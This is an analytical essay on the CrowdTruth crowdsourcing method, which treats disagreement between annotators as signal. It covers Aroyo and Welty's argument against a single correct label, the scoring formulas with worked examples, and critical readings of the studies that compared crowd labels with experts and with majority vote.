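# CrowdTruth and the claim that disagreement between annotators is signal

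## The case against a single correct label

CrowdTruth is a data-labelling method in which many people label the same item, such as a sentence, image or sound. It treats their disagreement as information about the item, the available labels and the annotators. Lora Aroyo, a computer scientist at VU University Amsterdam, and Chris Welty, of IBM Research and later Google, developed it from 2012 onwards. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) makes the general case for the method by attacking seven "myths" of human annotation. One of these, that every item has one correct label, underlies most of the others.

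### Gold labels and how researchers judge them

A system that learns to classify things needs labeled examples. People label a modest number of items, and developers train the system on some of them and test it on the rest by counting how often its output matches the human label. Researchers call the label that counts as correct the gold label, and a collection of such labels a gold standard, or ground truth.

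Somebody has to check whether the gold labels are any good, and usually there is no answer key. So researchers check people against each other. They give the same items to two or more annotators and measure inter-annotator agreement, i.e. how often the labels match. Raw agreement flatters easy tasks, because two people who guess at random between two labels will still match half the time. The usual remedy is a coefficient such as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

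kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two annotators agree on 80% of items, and chance would give 50%. They beat chance by 30 points out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The correction matters most when one label dominates. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives the example of a dataset in which 95% of utterances are statements and 5% are requests for information. Annotators who guessed in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of items, so 90% observed agreement is worse than guessing. In Artstein and Poesio's own projects, only chance-corrected agreement above 0.8 went with labels of reasonable quality, though they doubt that one threshold suits every purpose.

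According to Artstein and Poesio, a low kappa means either that some annotators are wrong or that the labelling scheme does not suit the data. They also warn that a high kappa does not prove the labels are correct, since two observers can share a prejudice and both be mistaken. Aroyo and Welty think that labelling projects have forgotten this warning and made agreement the goal. They add a third explanation for a low kappa, which is that the item itself may support more than one reading.

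### Medical relations and Watson

In *Harnessing Disagreement for Event Semantics*, presented at a workshop on events in text, Welty and Aroyo (2012) first proposed that disagreement between annotators is signal. Experiments on medical text followed in 2013, when IBM was adapting Watson, the question-answering system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, to medicine. IBM gave Aroyo two awards for work on collecting ground truth for that effort.

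Aroyo and Welty (2013), in *Harnessing Disagreement in Crowdsourcing a Relation Extraction Gold Standard*, describe a conventional labelling task in which experts annotated five medical relations. The task took eight months to set up before kappa passed 0.60, and its instructions ran to ten pages. Experts argued vehemently for their own interpretations, and the compromises that settled these arguments sometimes left nobody very satisfied.

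Most of the evidence in the 2015 article comes from work on medical relation extraction, the task of deciding which relation a sentence expresses between two marked terms. Aroyo and Welty took 12 relations, such as TREATS, CAUSES and SIDE EFFECT, from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large resource of medical terms and relations. The sentences came from Wikipedia's medical articles. They paid workers on CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing platform, instead of using experts. Workers ticked every relation they thought the sentence expressed, or NONE, or OTHER for a relation missing from the list. The general instructions were two sentences long, and each relation came with a definition and an example.

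### Six of the myths

Aroyo and Welty argue against "one truth" using a sentence about gadolinium agents, which doctors inject to sharpen medical scans. The sentence reports that patients with severe kidney failure who receive these agents show signs of a disease called nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Annotators disagreed about whether it expresses CAUSES or SIDE EFFECT. In the strict sense, a cause is enough to produce its effect, whereas a side effect is a condition that may arise from a drug. But neither experts nor lay workers could tell which of the two a sentence expressed, and Aroyo and Welty conclude that the correct reading is "a matter of opinion".

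Two sentences about antibiotics and typhus illustrate the case against the second myth, "disagreement is bad". One calls antibiotics the first line treatment for typhus, and every worker chose TREATS. The other reports that during the Second World War, when antibiotics were scarce, people used DDT to control the insects that spread typhus. It only implies that antibiotics treat typhus, since otherwise the shortage would not have mattered, and workers' answers were a mix of TREATS and PREVENTS. This is probably the best example in the article, because the split reflects a visible difference between the sentences, and developers can use it to tell that the first is a better training example of TREATS than the second.

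The same two sentences show the problem with the sixth myth, "all examples are created equal". Ordinary scoring penalises a system equally for getting either sentence wrong, even though people cannot agree on the vague one. Aroyo and Welty would give the clear sentence more weight, using scores computed from the workers' votes. They prefer this to asking each annotator how clear a sentence is, because individuals tend to use scales such as high, medium and low inconsistently.

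The third myth is that "detailed guidelines help". When agreement is low, the usual response is to add rules until the annotators agree, which Aroyo and Welty call "perfuming" the scores. Their example comes from ACE, a programme that produced standard datasets for relation extraction. Its 2002 guidelines required annotators to assume that geographic relations are static. Annotators therefore had to mark Monica Lewinsky as located in Washington in a sentence where she has come "here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital", though on one clear reading she is no longer there. Agreement on this label shows only that the annotators followed the rule.

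The 2013 experiments also provide evidence in favour of guidelines. In an early trial, the workers' answers on DIAGNOSES differed from the experts' because lay people understood the word differently from its medical definition, a drug or test that confirms a disease. Aroyo and Welty then added a short definition and an example for each relation, and the workers' answers came to match the experts'. The earlier disagreement had carried no information about the sentences, so removing it only improved the data. The argument against guidelines therefore supports a more modest rule, that instructions should explain the question without dictating the answer in unclear cases. It is not always easy to tell explaining from dictating.

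The objection to the fourth myth, "one is enough", is less controversial. In standard practice, a single annotator labels most items, often more than 90%, and several annotators label only the remainder, which the project uses to measure agreement. But some sentences had five or six popular interpretations, and one person cannot supply them all. A single label per sentence would also have hidden that OTHER was the most common choice in an early trial, which suggested that the list of relations fitted the sentences badly. Aroyo and Welty settled on about 15 workers per sentence. Artstein and Poesio, who write from within the agreement tradition, also recommend using more annotators, to reduce the effect of personal bias.

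Aroyo and Welty challenge the seventh myth, "once done, forever valid", with an example but no data. Their example is a sentence about Osama bin Laden using money from his construction company to support fighters in Afghanistan against Soviet forces. They suppose that annotators in the 1990s would have labelled him a hero, and annotators after 2001 a terrorist. They admit that they had only begun to look into this myth. They are right that labels of this kind go out of date. But the example shows little about truth, because what changed in 2001 was mainly what bin Laden had done and what annotators knew about him, so the earlier label could have been correct for its date and still need replacing later.

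### Whether experts label better

Aroyo and Welty give more numbers against the fifth myth, "experts are better", than against any other. With 30 workers per sentence, the crowd's answers covered 91% of the experts' annotations. The experts agreed with each other on only 30% of sentences, and the crowd's most popular answer matched 95% of what the experts agreed on.

These figures are weaker than they look. With 30 workers, almost any plausible relation will attract at least one vote, so high coverage is close to automatic and we can learn little from it about how many bad answers came with the good ones. Aroyo and Welty had reported the same 30% in 2013, from a small first trial with two experts. The options then included overlapping forms such as TREATS, MAY TREAT and TREATED BY, which the researchers later dropped because nobody could tell them apart. Two experts who read a sentence the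 same way could easily have chosen different forms. The 2013 report gives coverage as 81% and 85%, but the later article gives 91% and 95% and doesn't explain the change.

The accuracy comparison comes from a later round in which 15 workers per sentence and two experts did the same task, and two other experts judged the results. For each sentence, the judges decided which of the 12 relations were reasonable readings. The crowd counted as correct on a relation if the relation was reasonable and got at least one vote, or was unreasonable and got none. The same rule applied to the pair of experts. The judges also decided whether the most popular relation was the best interpretation of the sentence (TOP) and whether the popular relations were in the right order (RANK). The 2015 article prints the TOP and RANK rows without explaining them.

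| Accuracy | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 relations, average | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| ASSOCIATED WITH alone | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| The other 11 relations, average | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TOP | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| RANK | 0.73 | 0.98 |

The crowd leads only because of one relation, ASSOCIATED WITH. It is so general that the judges thought it should overlap with most of the others, so an annotator who ticked only TREATS could lose a mark. A pair of experts will miss it more often than a group of 15 workers. Without ASSOCIATED WITH, the experts lead 0.84 to 0.80, and on TOP and RANK they are far ahead.

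In the crowd's defense, the judges were strict. One sentence described methylergometrine as a drug "to prevent or control" bleeding. Eight workers chose TREATS and five chose PREVENTS, and the crowd failed on RANK because the judges thought the sentence expressed both equally clearly. In another sentence, the word "pneumonia" appeared twice, and 12 of 15 workers chose CAUSES for the marked pair of terms. The sentence did express that relation, but with the other mention of pneumonia, so the judges counted the answer as wrong. According to Aroyo and Welty, the crowd's top answer was unreasonable only in cases of this sort. The judges were also experts, so they may have tended to read sentences the same way as the experts whose work they judged.

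Experts tended to make the mistake of marking a relation they knew to be true even when the sentence did not express it. One sentence mentions the first physician to identify the relationship between hemophilia and hemophilic arthropathy, a joint disease. Medical experts marked CAUSES because they knew hemophilia causes the joint disease. Lay workers, who mostly did not know this, read the sentence literally and marked no relation. The literal answer is better for training a system to read.

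Aroyo and Welty also cite two tagging projects, for video and for museum collections, in which only 14% of lay users' tags appeared in the professionals' vocabulary or documentation. That is a good reason to collect lay tags for a search engine, but it is irrelevant to who labels medical sentences more accurately. Judging by the 2013 numbers, a crowd came close to experts at finding the range of reasonable readings but did clearly worse at picking the best one. Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty later returned to the comparison in *Achieving Expert-Level Annotation Quality with CrowdTruth*.

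### What the argument needs

The 2015 article opens with a claim that goes far beyond this evidence. Aroyo and Welty write that, outside mathematics, "truth is entirely relative and is most closely related to agreement ...". They had been more careful in the abstract of *Crowd Truth*, a 2013 conference paper, where they held only that disagreement reflects ambiguity "for certain annotation tasks". The bolder language has lasted, and Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), in a review of annotation research from 2020 to 2025, still trace the ground truth paradigm to a "positivistic fallacy".

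The article also makes the practical claim that a single label discards information about ambiguous items. Every worker chose TREATS for the clear typhus sentence, while the vote on the methylergometrine sentence was eight for TREATS and five for PREVENTS. If the most popular answer becomes the gold label, both sentences are labeled TREATS, and people who use the dataset can't see that workers disagreed about one of them. Even someone who believes that every sentence has exactly one correct reading should want to know which sentences people find hard to interpret.

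So the practical claim does not need the relativism, and is arguably better off without it, because Aroyo and Welty repeatedly assume in their own examples that annotators can agree and still be wrong. They object to the Lewinsky label even though annotators following the ACE rules would agree on it. They fault the experts for marking a relation that the hemophilia sentence does not express, and the experts would presumably still be wrong if all of them had marked it. Their measure of accuracy depends on judges who reject some readings as unreasonable, however many workers chose them. If truth were consensus, majority vote would be the natural way to find it, and that is roughly the practice they want to replace.

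The claim that annotator disagreement is signal can be read more charitably as a claim about meaning. Words mean what they do because of how people use them, so competent readers' reactions help determine what a sentence expresses. That seems plausible, and it would explain why a spread of readings can be a better answer than any single one. But this argument applies only to questions of meaning. A vote does not determine whether antibiotics cure typhus or whether eight workers chose TREATS.

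It is also doubtful that conventional practice rests on the ideal of one truth. Evert and Baroni's lecture slides, *Inter-annotator agreement*, start from the premise that linguistic categories have no ground truth beyond human judgement. They give this as the reason to measure agreement. Researchers cannot measure correctness directly, so they measure consistency and assume that high consistency implies correct labels. The Lewinsky case is a good argument against that assumption, but the argument doesn't depend on a theory of truth.

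Annotators could not tell CAUSES from SIDE EFFECT in the gadolinium sentence, and Aroyo and Welty infer that there is no one true interpretation. One could equally infer that the categories were badly drawn, and they are the problem under either definition of a cause. In the ordinary sense, a drug causes its side effects, and Aroyo and Welty concede that on this view the annotators were not disagreeing at all. In the strict sense, a cause must be sufficient to produce the disease. On that definition, the sentence arguably has a right answer, since it does not assert that gadolinium is sufficient.

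One way to test whether disagreement comes from the categories is to redraw them and see whether it goes away. Artstein and Poesio describe a case in the labelling of verb senses, where dictionaries make finer distinctions than annotators can. When researchers grouped related senses together, agreement rose from 71% to 82%. Some of that rise would be expected from having fewer options, but it suggests that part of the original disagreement came from the dictionary's distinctions. The remaining 18% might come from the sentences or from the annotators. Similarly, Aroyo and Welty still saw disagreement with every list of relations they tried, even after dropping the overlapping ones. The vague typhus sentence supports their case much better than the gadolinium sentence does, because the reader has to infer something the writer left out, and annotators would disagree about that however the categories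 were drawn.

Aroyo and Welty qualify the slogan that disagreement is "not noise but signal" by tracing disagreement to three sources: the sentence may be vague, the relations may overlap, or a worker may be doing the job badly. Suppose ten workers choose CAUSES for a sentence and five choose SIDE EFFECT. The sentence may be unclear, the two options may be hard to distinguish in any sentence, or the five may have clicked at random to get paid. The split alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, which call for different responses: giving the sentence less weight, merging the options, or discarding the five workers' answers. Distinguishing them requires looking at how the same workers answered other sentences and how often workers split between the same two options elsewhere.

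## Collecting the judgments and computing the scores

To make that comparison possible, CrowdTruth has many workers label each item and each worker label many items.

### Setting up the task

In a closed task, workers choose from a fixed list of answers, such as the medical relations, while in an open-ended task they supply their own, such as keywords for a sound. A closed list needs the options NONE and OTHER. Without them, a worker who sees no relation, or sees one that isn't listed, has to choose a wrong answer, and the result looks like ambiguity in the sentence. Aroyo and Welty also recommend keeping the list fairly short, so that workers have a reasonable chance of agreeing. When they studied where news events took place, they mapped the answers onto a hierarchy of continents, countries and cities, which let them compare sentences.

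NONE is usually the quickest answer, so workers can choose it to avoid doing the task properly. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, applied CrowdTruth to medical relations, events in tweets, events in news sentences, and sounds. In the first two tasks, workers who chose NONE had to explain in a text box why nothing on the list applied. In the news task, workers who marked three events or fewer had to explain why there were no others. The explanations did not count towards the labels, but were required so that workers would save less time by skipping the work.

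The instructions should be short, because workers won't read long ones. Splitting the job into smaller questions also helps. *CrowdTruth* (Inel, Khamkham and colleagues, 2014) describes software that did this for medical text. Workers judged whether the marked terms were complete in one task, which relations held between them in another, and the direction of the relation in a third. Setting the pay takes some trial and error. For the four tasks, the researchers started at one cent per judgment and raised the rate until most workers rated it as fair. The final rates were between one and five cents.

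### How many workers should see each item

Aroyo and Welty had 10, 20 and 30 workers annotate each of 30 sentences, using a list of 16 medical relations. The overall mix of answers looked the same with 20 and 30 workers but different with 10, and in further trials 15 was the lowest number that gave a stable mix. Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction*, found that 10 workers were enough. The four-task study found a different number for each task. It measured quality by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the labels include wrong answers or miss right ones.

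| Task | Workers per item | What the researchers tracked | Stable at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical relations, 2015 article | 10 to 50 | Mix of answers | 15 to 20 |
| Medical relations, 2016 study | 15 | Answers to each sentence, and F1 | 10 |
| Medical relations, four-task study | 15 | F1 | 8 |
| Events in tweets | 7 | F1 | 5 |
| Events in news | 15 | F1 | 10 |
| Sounds | 10 | F1 | Still rising at 10 |

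These numbers are rough. The 2015 graph adds up the answers to all 30 sentences, and a total can be stable while individual sentences are not. The 2016 study measured how far each new worker shifted the counts for an individual sentence. But an eleventh vote will shift the counts less than a third vote does, whatever the workers think, which explains some of the levelling off. The plateau for tweets is based on only two workers beyond the fifth. The table does show fairly well that the number of workers needed depends on the task and is larger when workers can write whatever they like.

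Cost is the obvious objection to using more workers. In the 2016 study, 15 workers cost $0.66 per sentence, while a single judgment from a medical student cost about $2.00. (The study describes the crowd's price as two thirds of the expert's, but these figures make it one third.)

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports that three to five ratings per item is still common practice. It addresses the slightly different question of how many ratings are needed to tell reliably which of two AI models is better. An earlier paper by the same group, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues), found that 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if each item had more than 10. That calculation treated ratings of different items as independent, but in practice the same person rates many items, and someone who is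 strict about one chatbot reply is probably strict about the next.

The newer paper keeps track of who gave each rating. It uses 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people all rated for safety, and compares a simulated model with a copy that has 30% of its responses randomly altered. For most metrics, the smallest budgets that could tell the two apart used 40 or 100 ratings per conversation, and 100 was the most Pandita and colleagues tried. But on a dataset of toxic comments, one rating per comment was enough for several metrics, including accuracy. In image annotation, the simulations in *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) show that agreement scores gain little beyond six to eight annotators. So 10 to 15 workers is a reasonable starting point for a task like annotating medical relations, but a project should run its own pilot.

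### From answers to counts

CrowdTruth's developers draw the three sources of disagreement as a "triangle of disagreement", with the item, the worker and the answer option at its corners. It adapts a 1923 diagram by Ogden and Richards that links a sign, the thing it refers to and the person interpreting it. The triangle shows how a problem at one corner affects the measurements at the other two. For instance, an unclear sentence can make good workers look unreliable and distinct relations look interchangeable.

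For each item, a worker's answer becomes a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every option the worker chose. Adding all the workers' rows gives the item vector, which is the number of votes for each option.

Open-ended answers need to be grouped before scoring, or every synonym and misspelling would count as disagreement. For the sounds, Dumitrache and colleagues corrected spelling, reduced words to their stems, and clustered keywords with similar meanings using word2vec, a model that represents words based on the words that appear near them. For the news sentences, they removed very common words such as "the" and split the highlighted phrases into single words. Each word in the sentence then served as an answer option.

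Grouping can't remove every spurious disagreement. In their example, ten workers describe a sound. Three write "dog barking", two "walking", five "animal", one "echo" and one "loud". Someone who writes "animal" is not disagreeing with someone who writes "dog barking", but the two answers are separate options in the item vector, just as incompatible answers would be.

### The version 1 score

The main output of CrowdTruth is the item-option score, which is meant to measure how clearly an item expresses an option. Version 1.0 was for closed tasks, and version 1.1 extended it to open-ended ones. Both use the cosine between the item vector and a vector that has a one for the option in question and zeros elsewhere. This simplifies to:

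item-option score = votes for the option / √(sum of the squared votes for every option)

For the sound, the squares add up to 9 + 4 + 25 + 1 + 1 = 40, and the square root of 40 is 6.32. "Animal" therefore scores 5 / 6.32 = 0.79. The published scores are:

| | dog barking | walking | animal | echo | loud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of the ten workers | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
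| Version 1 score | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Half the workers chose "animal", yet it scores 0.79, and the five scores add up to 1.87. Aroyo and Welty read the score as the probability that the sentence expresses the relation. A sum above 1 is acceptable in itself, because a sound can be both loud and made by an animal, and even the vote shares add up to 1.2. A more serious problem is that the score depends on how the other votes are spread. Suppose ten workers choose one option each and five choose TREATS. TREATS scores 0.71 if the other five all choose PREVENTS, but 0.91 if they choose five different relations. That may be sensible for a measure of how far one option stands out, but it's hard to see why scattered dissent should make TREATS more probable. The score also doesn't depend on the number of workers, so an option would score 1 if it got the only vote from a single worker.

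An item's clarity is its highest score. Aroyo and Welty contrast a sentence that has a clarity of 1, because all 13 votes went to SYMPTOM, with a confusing sentence whose clarity they report as 0.61. However, the votes they print for the second sentence are 2, 2, 1, 3 and 4, which give 4 / √34 = 0.69. The sentence is unclear either way, but anyone checking an implementation against the article should expect 0.69.

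Each option also has a clarity score, which is its highest score on any item. In the 20 sentences whose votes the article prints, MANIFESTATION never scores above 0.43, whereas SYMPTOM reaches 1. MANIFESTATION's low score fits Aroyo and Welty's remark that they could not find examples of it in medical texts, and would be a good reason to drop the option. Another score measures how often workers who choose one option for a sentence also choose a second, which helps to find pairs that workers may be confusing, such as CAUSES and SIDE EFFECT.

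Version 1 has three measures for workers. The first compares a worker's answers with the combined answers of everyone else, and the second compares them with each other worker's answers separately. The third is the average number of options a worker ticks per item. It is included because someone who ticks nearly every option will overlap with everybody and so appear to agree.

### Version 2.0

Version 1 calculates these scores separately. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) makes each score depend on the others, to avoid mistaking bad work for ambiguity in an item, or the reverse. W(i) is the quality of worker i, Q(n) the quality of item n, and R(a) the quality of option a, all between 0 and 1.

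The basic ingredient is a cosine between two sets of answers, x and y, in which clearer options count for more. The sums run over the options:

cos(x, y) = Σ R(a)·x(a)·y(a) / √(Σ R(a)·x(a)² × Σ R(a)·y(a)²)

If two workers each choose one option, this is 1 when they choose the same one and 0 when they don't. Item quality is the average cosine over all pairs of workers who labelled the item, with more weight on pairs of good workers:

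Q(n) = Σ W(i)·W(j)·cos(i, j) / Σ W(i)·W(j)

Worker quality is the product of two kinds of agreement. The first compares the worker with the combined answers of everyone else on each item, and the second with each other worker individually:

W(i) = agreement with the rest × agreement with individuals

agreement with the rest = Σ Q(n)·cos(i, rest) / Σ Q(n)

agreement with individuals = Σ W(j)·Q(n)·cos(i, j) / Σ W(j)·Q(n)

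Option quality asks how likely worker i is to choose an option on an item where worker j chose it. Call this p(i|j). It is the share of j's items with that option on which i chose it too, counting clearer items for more. Averaging over all pairs of workers gives:

R(a) = Σ W(i)·W(j)·p(i|j) / Σ W(i)·W(j)

In open-ended tasks the options differ from item to item, so R(a) stays at 1. Finally, the new item-option score is a weighted share of the workers:

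item-option score = total W of the workers who chose the option / total W of all workers on the item

Version 2 drops the cosine used in version 1. If all ten workers in the sound example had equal weight, "animal" would score 0.50 in version 2 instead of the 0.79 it scores in version 1, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

Calculating W requires Q and R, but calculating Q requires W. The program therefore starts by setting every quality score to 1, which means trusting everyone and everything equally. It then repeatedly recalculates all the scores from their previous values until they stop changing. In the released code, as reproduced on Scrutinizer's *crowdtruth.models.metrics* page, the loop stops once every score changes by less than 0.001.

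### How a dissenter loses weight

A small example shows what the loop does. Three workers choose A or B on three items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | A | A | B |
| Worker 2 | A | A | B |
| Worker 3 | A | B | A |

All weights start at 1. Worker 1 agrees with worker 2 on three items out of three and with worker 3 on one out of three, so worker 1's agreement with individuals is 4/6 = 0.67. Against the combined answers of the other two workers, worker 1's cosine is 1 on the first item and 1/√2 = 0.71 on each of the other two, where the remaining workers are split between A and B. The average is 0.80, so worker 1's quality is 0.67 × 0.80 = 0.54. Worker 2 gets the same score.

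Worker 3 agrees with the others only on the first item. Both kinds of agreement are 1/3, so worker 3's quality is 0.33 × 0.33 = 0.11. Option quality is 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B.

On item 2, one of the three workers chose B, so B's share was 0.33 with equal weights. With the new weights, it is 0.11 / (0.54 + 0.54 + 0.11) = 0.09. The quality of item 2 was 0.33 with equal weights, since only one of the three pairs of workers agreed. With the new weights, it is 0.71, so the item now looks fairly clear even though no worker changed an answer.

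The loop partly corrects itself. On the second pass, items 2 and 3 have a quality of only 0.33, so worker 3's dissent on them counts for less, and worker 3 recovers to 0.36. But the same pass raises the quality of those items to 0.71, so the dissent counts for more on the third pass and worker 3 falls to 0.17. The workers' scores settle near 0.74, 0.74 and 0.18, with B's share on item 2 at 0.11 and the item's quality at 0.67. The released code penalizes dissent more because it also weights the other workers' combined answers by their quality, which the published formula does not. Its scores settle near 0.90, 0.90 and 0.16, and B's share at 0.08.

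This result is desirable if worker 3 was clicking at random. But the formulas would give the same result if worker 3 was the only one who read the items carefully. A method designed to preserve disagreement can therefore remove most of it when the same person keeps dissenting.

CrowdTruth's developers were aware of the danger. In version 1, Aroyo and Welty removed the least clear sentences before scoring workers, so that nobody was penalized for getting a bad batch. They labelled as low quality only workers who consistently disagreed with the crowd and did not generally agree with any other worker. The four-task study likewise looked for workers who constantly disagreed with others. It marked workers as spammers if their agreement scores fell outside the standard deviation for the task, and checked a sample by hand. This cut-off is relative, so a few workers may well fall outside it even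 when everybody is honest.

Version 2.0 protects dissenting workers mainly by giving unclear items less weight, and occasional dissent lowers a worker's score only a little. Suppose 15 workers label ten items and agree on everything, except that one of them dissents once. That worker scores 0.81 on the first pass and the others score 0.99. Worker quality is the product of two measures that both fall with dissent, so it drops roughly with the square of the agreement rate. A worker who dissented on half the items would score only about 0.25.

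The protection is much weaker for a minority that shares a point of view. Inel and colleagues wanted the comparison between individual workers to reveal such "communities of thought", whose members disagree with the crowd but agree among themselves. But version 2.0 averages each worker's agreement over all the other workers, so a small community will always do badly on that average. Suppose ten workers choose one answer on every item and the other five always choose the alternative, perhaps because the five find the items offensive and the ten do not. The five make up a third of the crowd, but their answer's share falls to 0.09 after one pass and towards zero with further passes. Giving unclear items less weight doesn't help, because all the items are equally unclear. If the 15 workers agreed on half of the items and used both options equally often, the five would keep just under a quarter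 of the weight on the rest.

The released code also saves the item-option scores from before the first pass, when every worker has a weight of 1 and the scores are plain vote shares. Comparing these with the final scores shows on which items the weighting has lowered the score of a minority answer. Someone can then read those items and decide whether the minority answer was reasonable.

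## Checking the scores against experts, majority votes and known spammers

CrowdTruth's developers tested the item-option scores by turning them into labels and measuring the labels' quality. Measuring quality requires first deciding which labels are correct, which is awkward for people who reject the idea of a single correct label. Much of the dispute about the results is over who decided which labels were correct.

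### Training a classifier on crowd labels

In the medical relation study, Dumitrache and colleagues trained a program, called a classifier, to decide whether a sentence expresses a given relation. They did this for CAUSES and TREATS, using 3,984 sentences from medical paper abstracts. An earlier project had collected the sentences by distant supervision, an automatic method that starts from pairs of terms that a database lists as related, such as antibiotics and typhus. It finds sentences that contain both terms and labels all of them as expressing the relation. Many of these labels are wrong, since a sentence can mention antibiotics and typhus for some other reason.

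Third-year medical students who had just taken the US licensing exam checked the automatic labels on a random sample of 975 sentences. Only one student checked each sentence, while fifteen crowd workers labelled each sentence in the full set.

The researchers trained the classifier separately on four sets of labels: the automatic ones, the students', those of one randomly picked worker, and the crowd's. Only the crowd's labels were weighted, using the version 1 score. A score of 0.5 or more became a "yes" weighted by the score, and a lower score became a "no" weighted by 1 minus the score. For example, ten workers chose CAUSES for a sentence about a complication of kidney failure. The sentence scored 0.96, so it was a strong positive example. A score of 0.55 would have given it less influence on what the classifier learned.

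F1 combines precision, the share of the classifier's "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of the true cases that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Trained on crowd labels, the classifier had a precision of 0.565 and a recall of 0.743 on CAUSES, which gives an F1 of 0.642. The other results were:

| Training labels | CAUSES, 975 sentences | TREATS, 975 sentences | CAUSES, 3,984 sentences | TREATS, 3,984 sentences |
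|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.642 | 0.854 | 0.640 | 0.880 |
| Medical students | 0.638 | 0.832 | – | – |
| Automatic | 0.575 | 0.856 | 0.619 | 0.736 |
| One worker | 0.483 | 0.811 | – | – |

Dumitrache and colleagues report that the difference between crowd and students on CAUSES is statistically significant, which is surprising for a gap of 0.004 in F1. Their test, McNemar's, compares how many sentences each classifier got right, not their F1 scores. Based on precision and recall, the crowd-trained classifier made roughly 83 mistakes, including false alarms, for every 100 sentences that express CAUSES, while the student-trained one made roughly 69. So the significant difference seems to be in the students' favour. The crowd's labels led the classifier to find more of the true cases but also raise more false alarms, and the two effects nearly cancel in F1. On TREATS, the differences between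 crowd, student and automatic labels were not significant.

Fifteen workers trained the classifier about as well as one medical student did, at a third of the cost. This result is useful, but weaker than showing that workers match experts in general. The researchers say that the students made mistakes and that several experts per sentence would have been better.

On the full set, training on the crowd's labels gave better results than training on the automatic ones for both relations. For TREATS, the automatic labels gave better results with fewer than 1,000 training sentences, but those results worsened as the researchers added more. Dumitrache and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned to label a sentence positive whenever the two terms were a drug and a disease, and that ambiguous sentences later made it less accurate. They conclude that weighting the training examples helps.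 But only the crowd's labels were weighted, and the researchers did not train a classifier on unweighted crowd labels, so the gain may have come entirely from having people read the sentences.

### Who decided what was correct

To test the classifiers, the researchers needed correct labels for the 975 sentences. They first picked the score threshold at which the crowd and the students agreed most often. They then accepted the labels on which the two groups agreed and decided the rest themselves.

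The team could not settle 47 cases, 32 for CAUSES and 15 for TREATS, and removed them. One concerned whether giving acetaminophen will prevent the pain of an immunization. The workers almost unanimously chose TREATS, with a score of 0.995, but the student had said no. Dumitrache and colleagues point out that removing these cases puts their method at a disadvantage, because CrowdTruth is designed to handle such sentences. The removal also means that the test provides little evidence of how well CrowdTruth handles them.

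They also proposed a weighted F1 that takes ambiguity into account. It weights a sentence by its item-option score if the correct label is "yes", and by 1 minus that score if the correct label is "no". Missing a clear case with a score of 0.9 therefore counts three times as much as missing a vague one with a score of 0.3. With this weighting, the crowd's lead over the students on CAUSES grew from 0.004 to 0.029.

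The weighted F1 uses the crowd's own scores as weights. If the workers overlook a relation that is present, its score will be low, and a classifier that repeats their mistake loses very little. The measure seems reasonable for comparing two classifiers trained on the same crowd labels, but it is not a neutral way to compare the crowd with anyone else.

### The comparison with majority vote

Dumitrache and colleagues' four-task study compared the labels directly, without using classifiers. Majority vote accepted every option that at least half of the workers chose, or the most popular one if none reached half. CrowdTruth accepted every option whose version 1 score reached a threshold, and the researchers reported the threshold that gave the highest F1.

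| Task | Items | CrowdTruth F1 | Majority vote F1 | Expert F1 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical relations | 975 | 0.908 | 0.847 | 0.895 | 0.6 |
| Events in tweets | 3,019 | 0.955 | 0.932 | – | 0.4 |
| Events in news | 200 | 0.956 | 0.544 | 0.963 | 0.05 |
| Sounds | 284 | 0.843 | 0.258 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

CrowdTruth scores higher than majority vote because its recall is higher. On the medical sentences, majority vote was more precise (0.924 against 0.860) but found only 78% of the correct answers, while CrowdTruth found 96%. On the news sentences, the two methods had nearly the same precision, but majority vote found 38% of the event words and CrowdTruth found 93%.

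The result for sounds follows almost automatically from how correct answers were defined. Dumitrache and colleagues accepted every crowd keyword as correct, except those from workers they had removed as spammers. They reasoned that "balloon popping" and "gunshot" could both reasonably describe the same sound, although probably at most one was its actual source. Under that definition, the best policy is to keep every keyword. A threshold of 0.1 nearly does this, since even a keyword from a single worker scored 0.15 in the dog-barking example. The gap between 0.843 and 0.258 therefore mostly reflects how many keywords each method kept.

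### The reviewers' objections

The journal *Semantic Web* publishes its peer reviews. In the round that ended in March 2018, two reviewers of the four-task paper by Dumitrache and colleagues recommended acceptance and two recommended rejection. One of the latter objected that the best threshold can only be found afterwards, by comparison with correct labels. A project that already has correct labels for everything does not need a crowd. Using the same labels to choose the threshold and to report the final F1 also makes the method look better than it is.

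Gerhard Wohlgenannt, who reviewed Dumitrache and colleagues' paper in 2017 and favoured publication, warned that a badly chosen threshold would do worse than majority vote. He also expected results of similar quality from simply lowering the share of workers required for a majority vote, for example to 30%.

I think this is the most important point in the reviews. The version 1 score divides the votes for every option on an item by the same number, so it always ranks the options by number of votes. It can only change how many votes an option needs to pass the threshold from one item to the next. If three of seven workers match a tweet to one event and four match it to another, the scores are 0.6 and 0.8. Both events pass the threshold of 0.4, while majority vote keeps only the second. A plain cut-off at 30% of the workers would also have kept both.

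Dumitrache and colleagues never ran a baseline that used plain vote shares with a tuned threshold. Their results are good evidence that half the votes is too high a threshold when an item can have several correct answers, but not that the CrowdTruth formula is better than counting votes. The same baseline would be informative for version 2.0, where the score is just the vote share before worker weights are applied.

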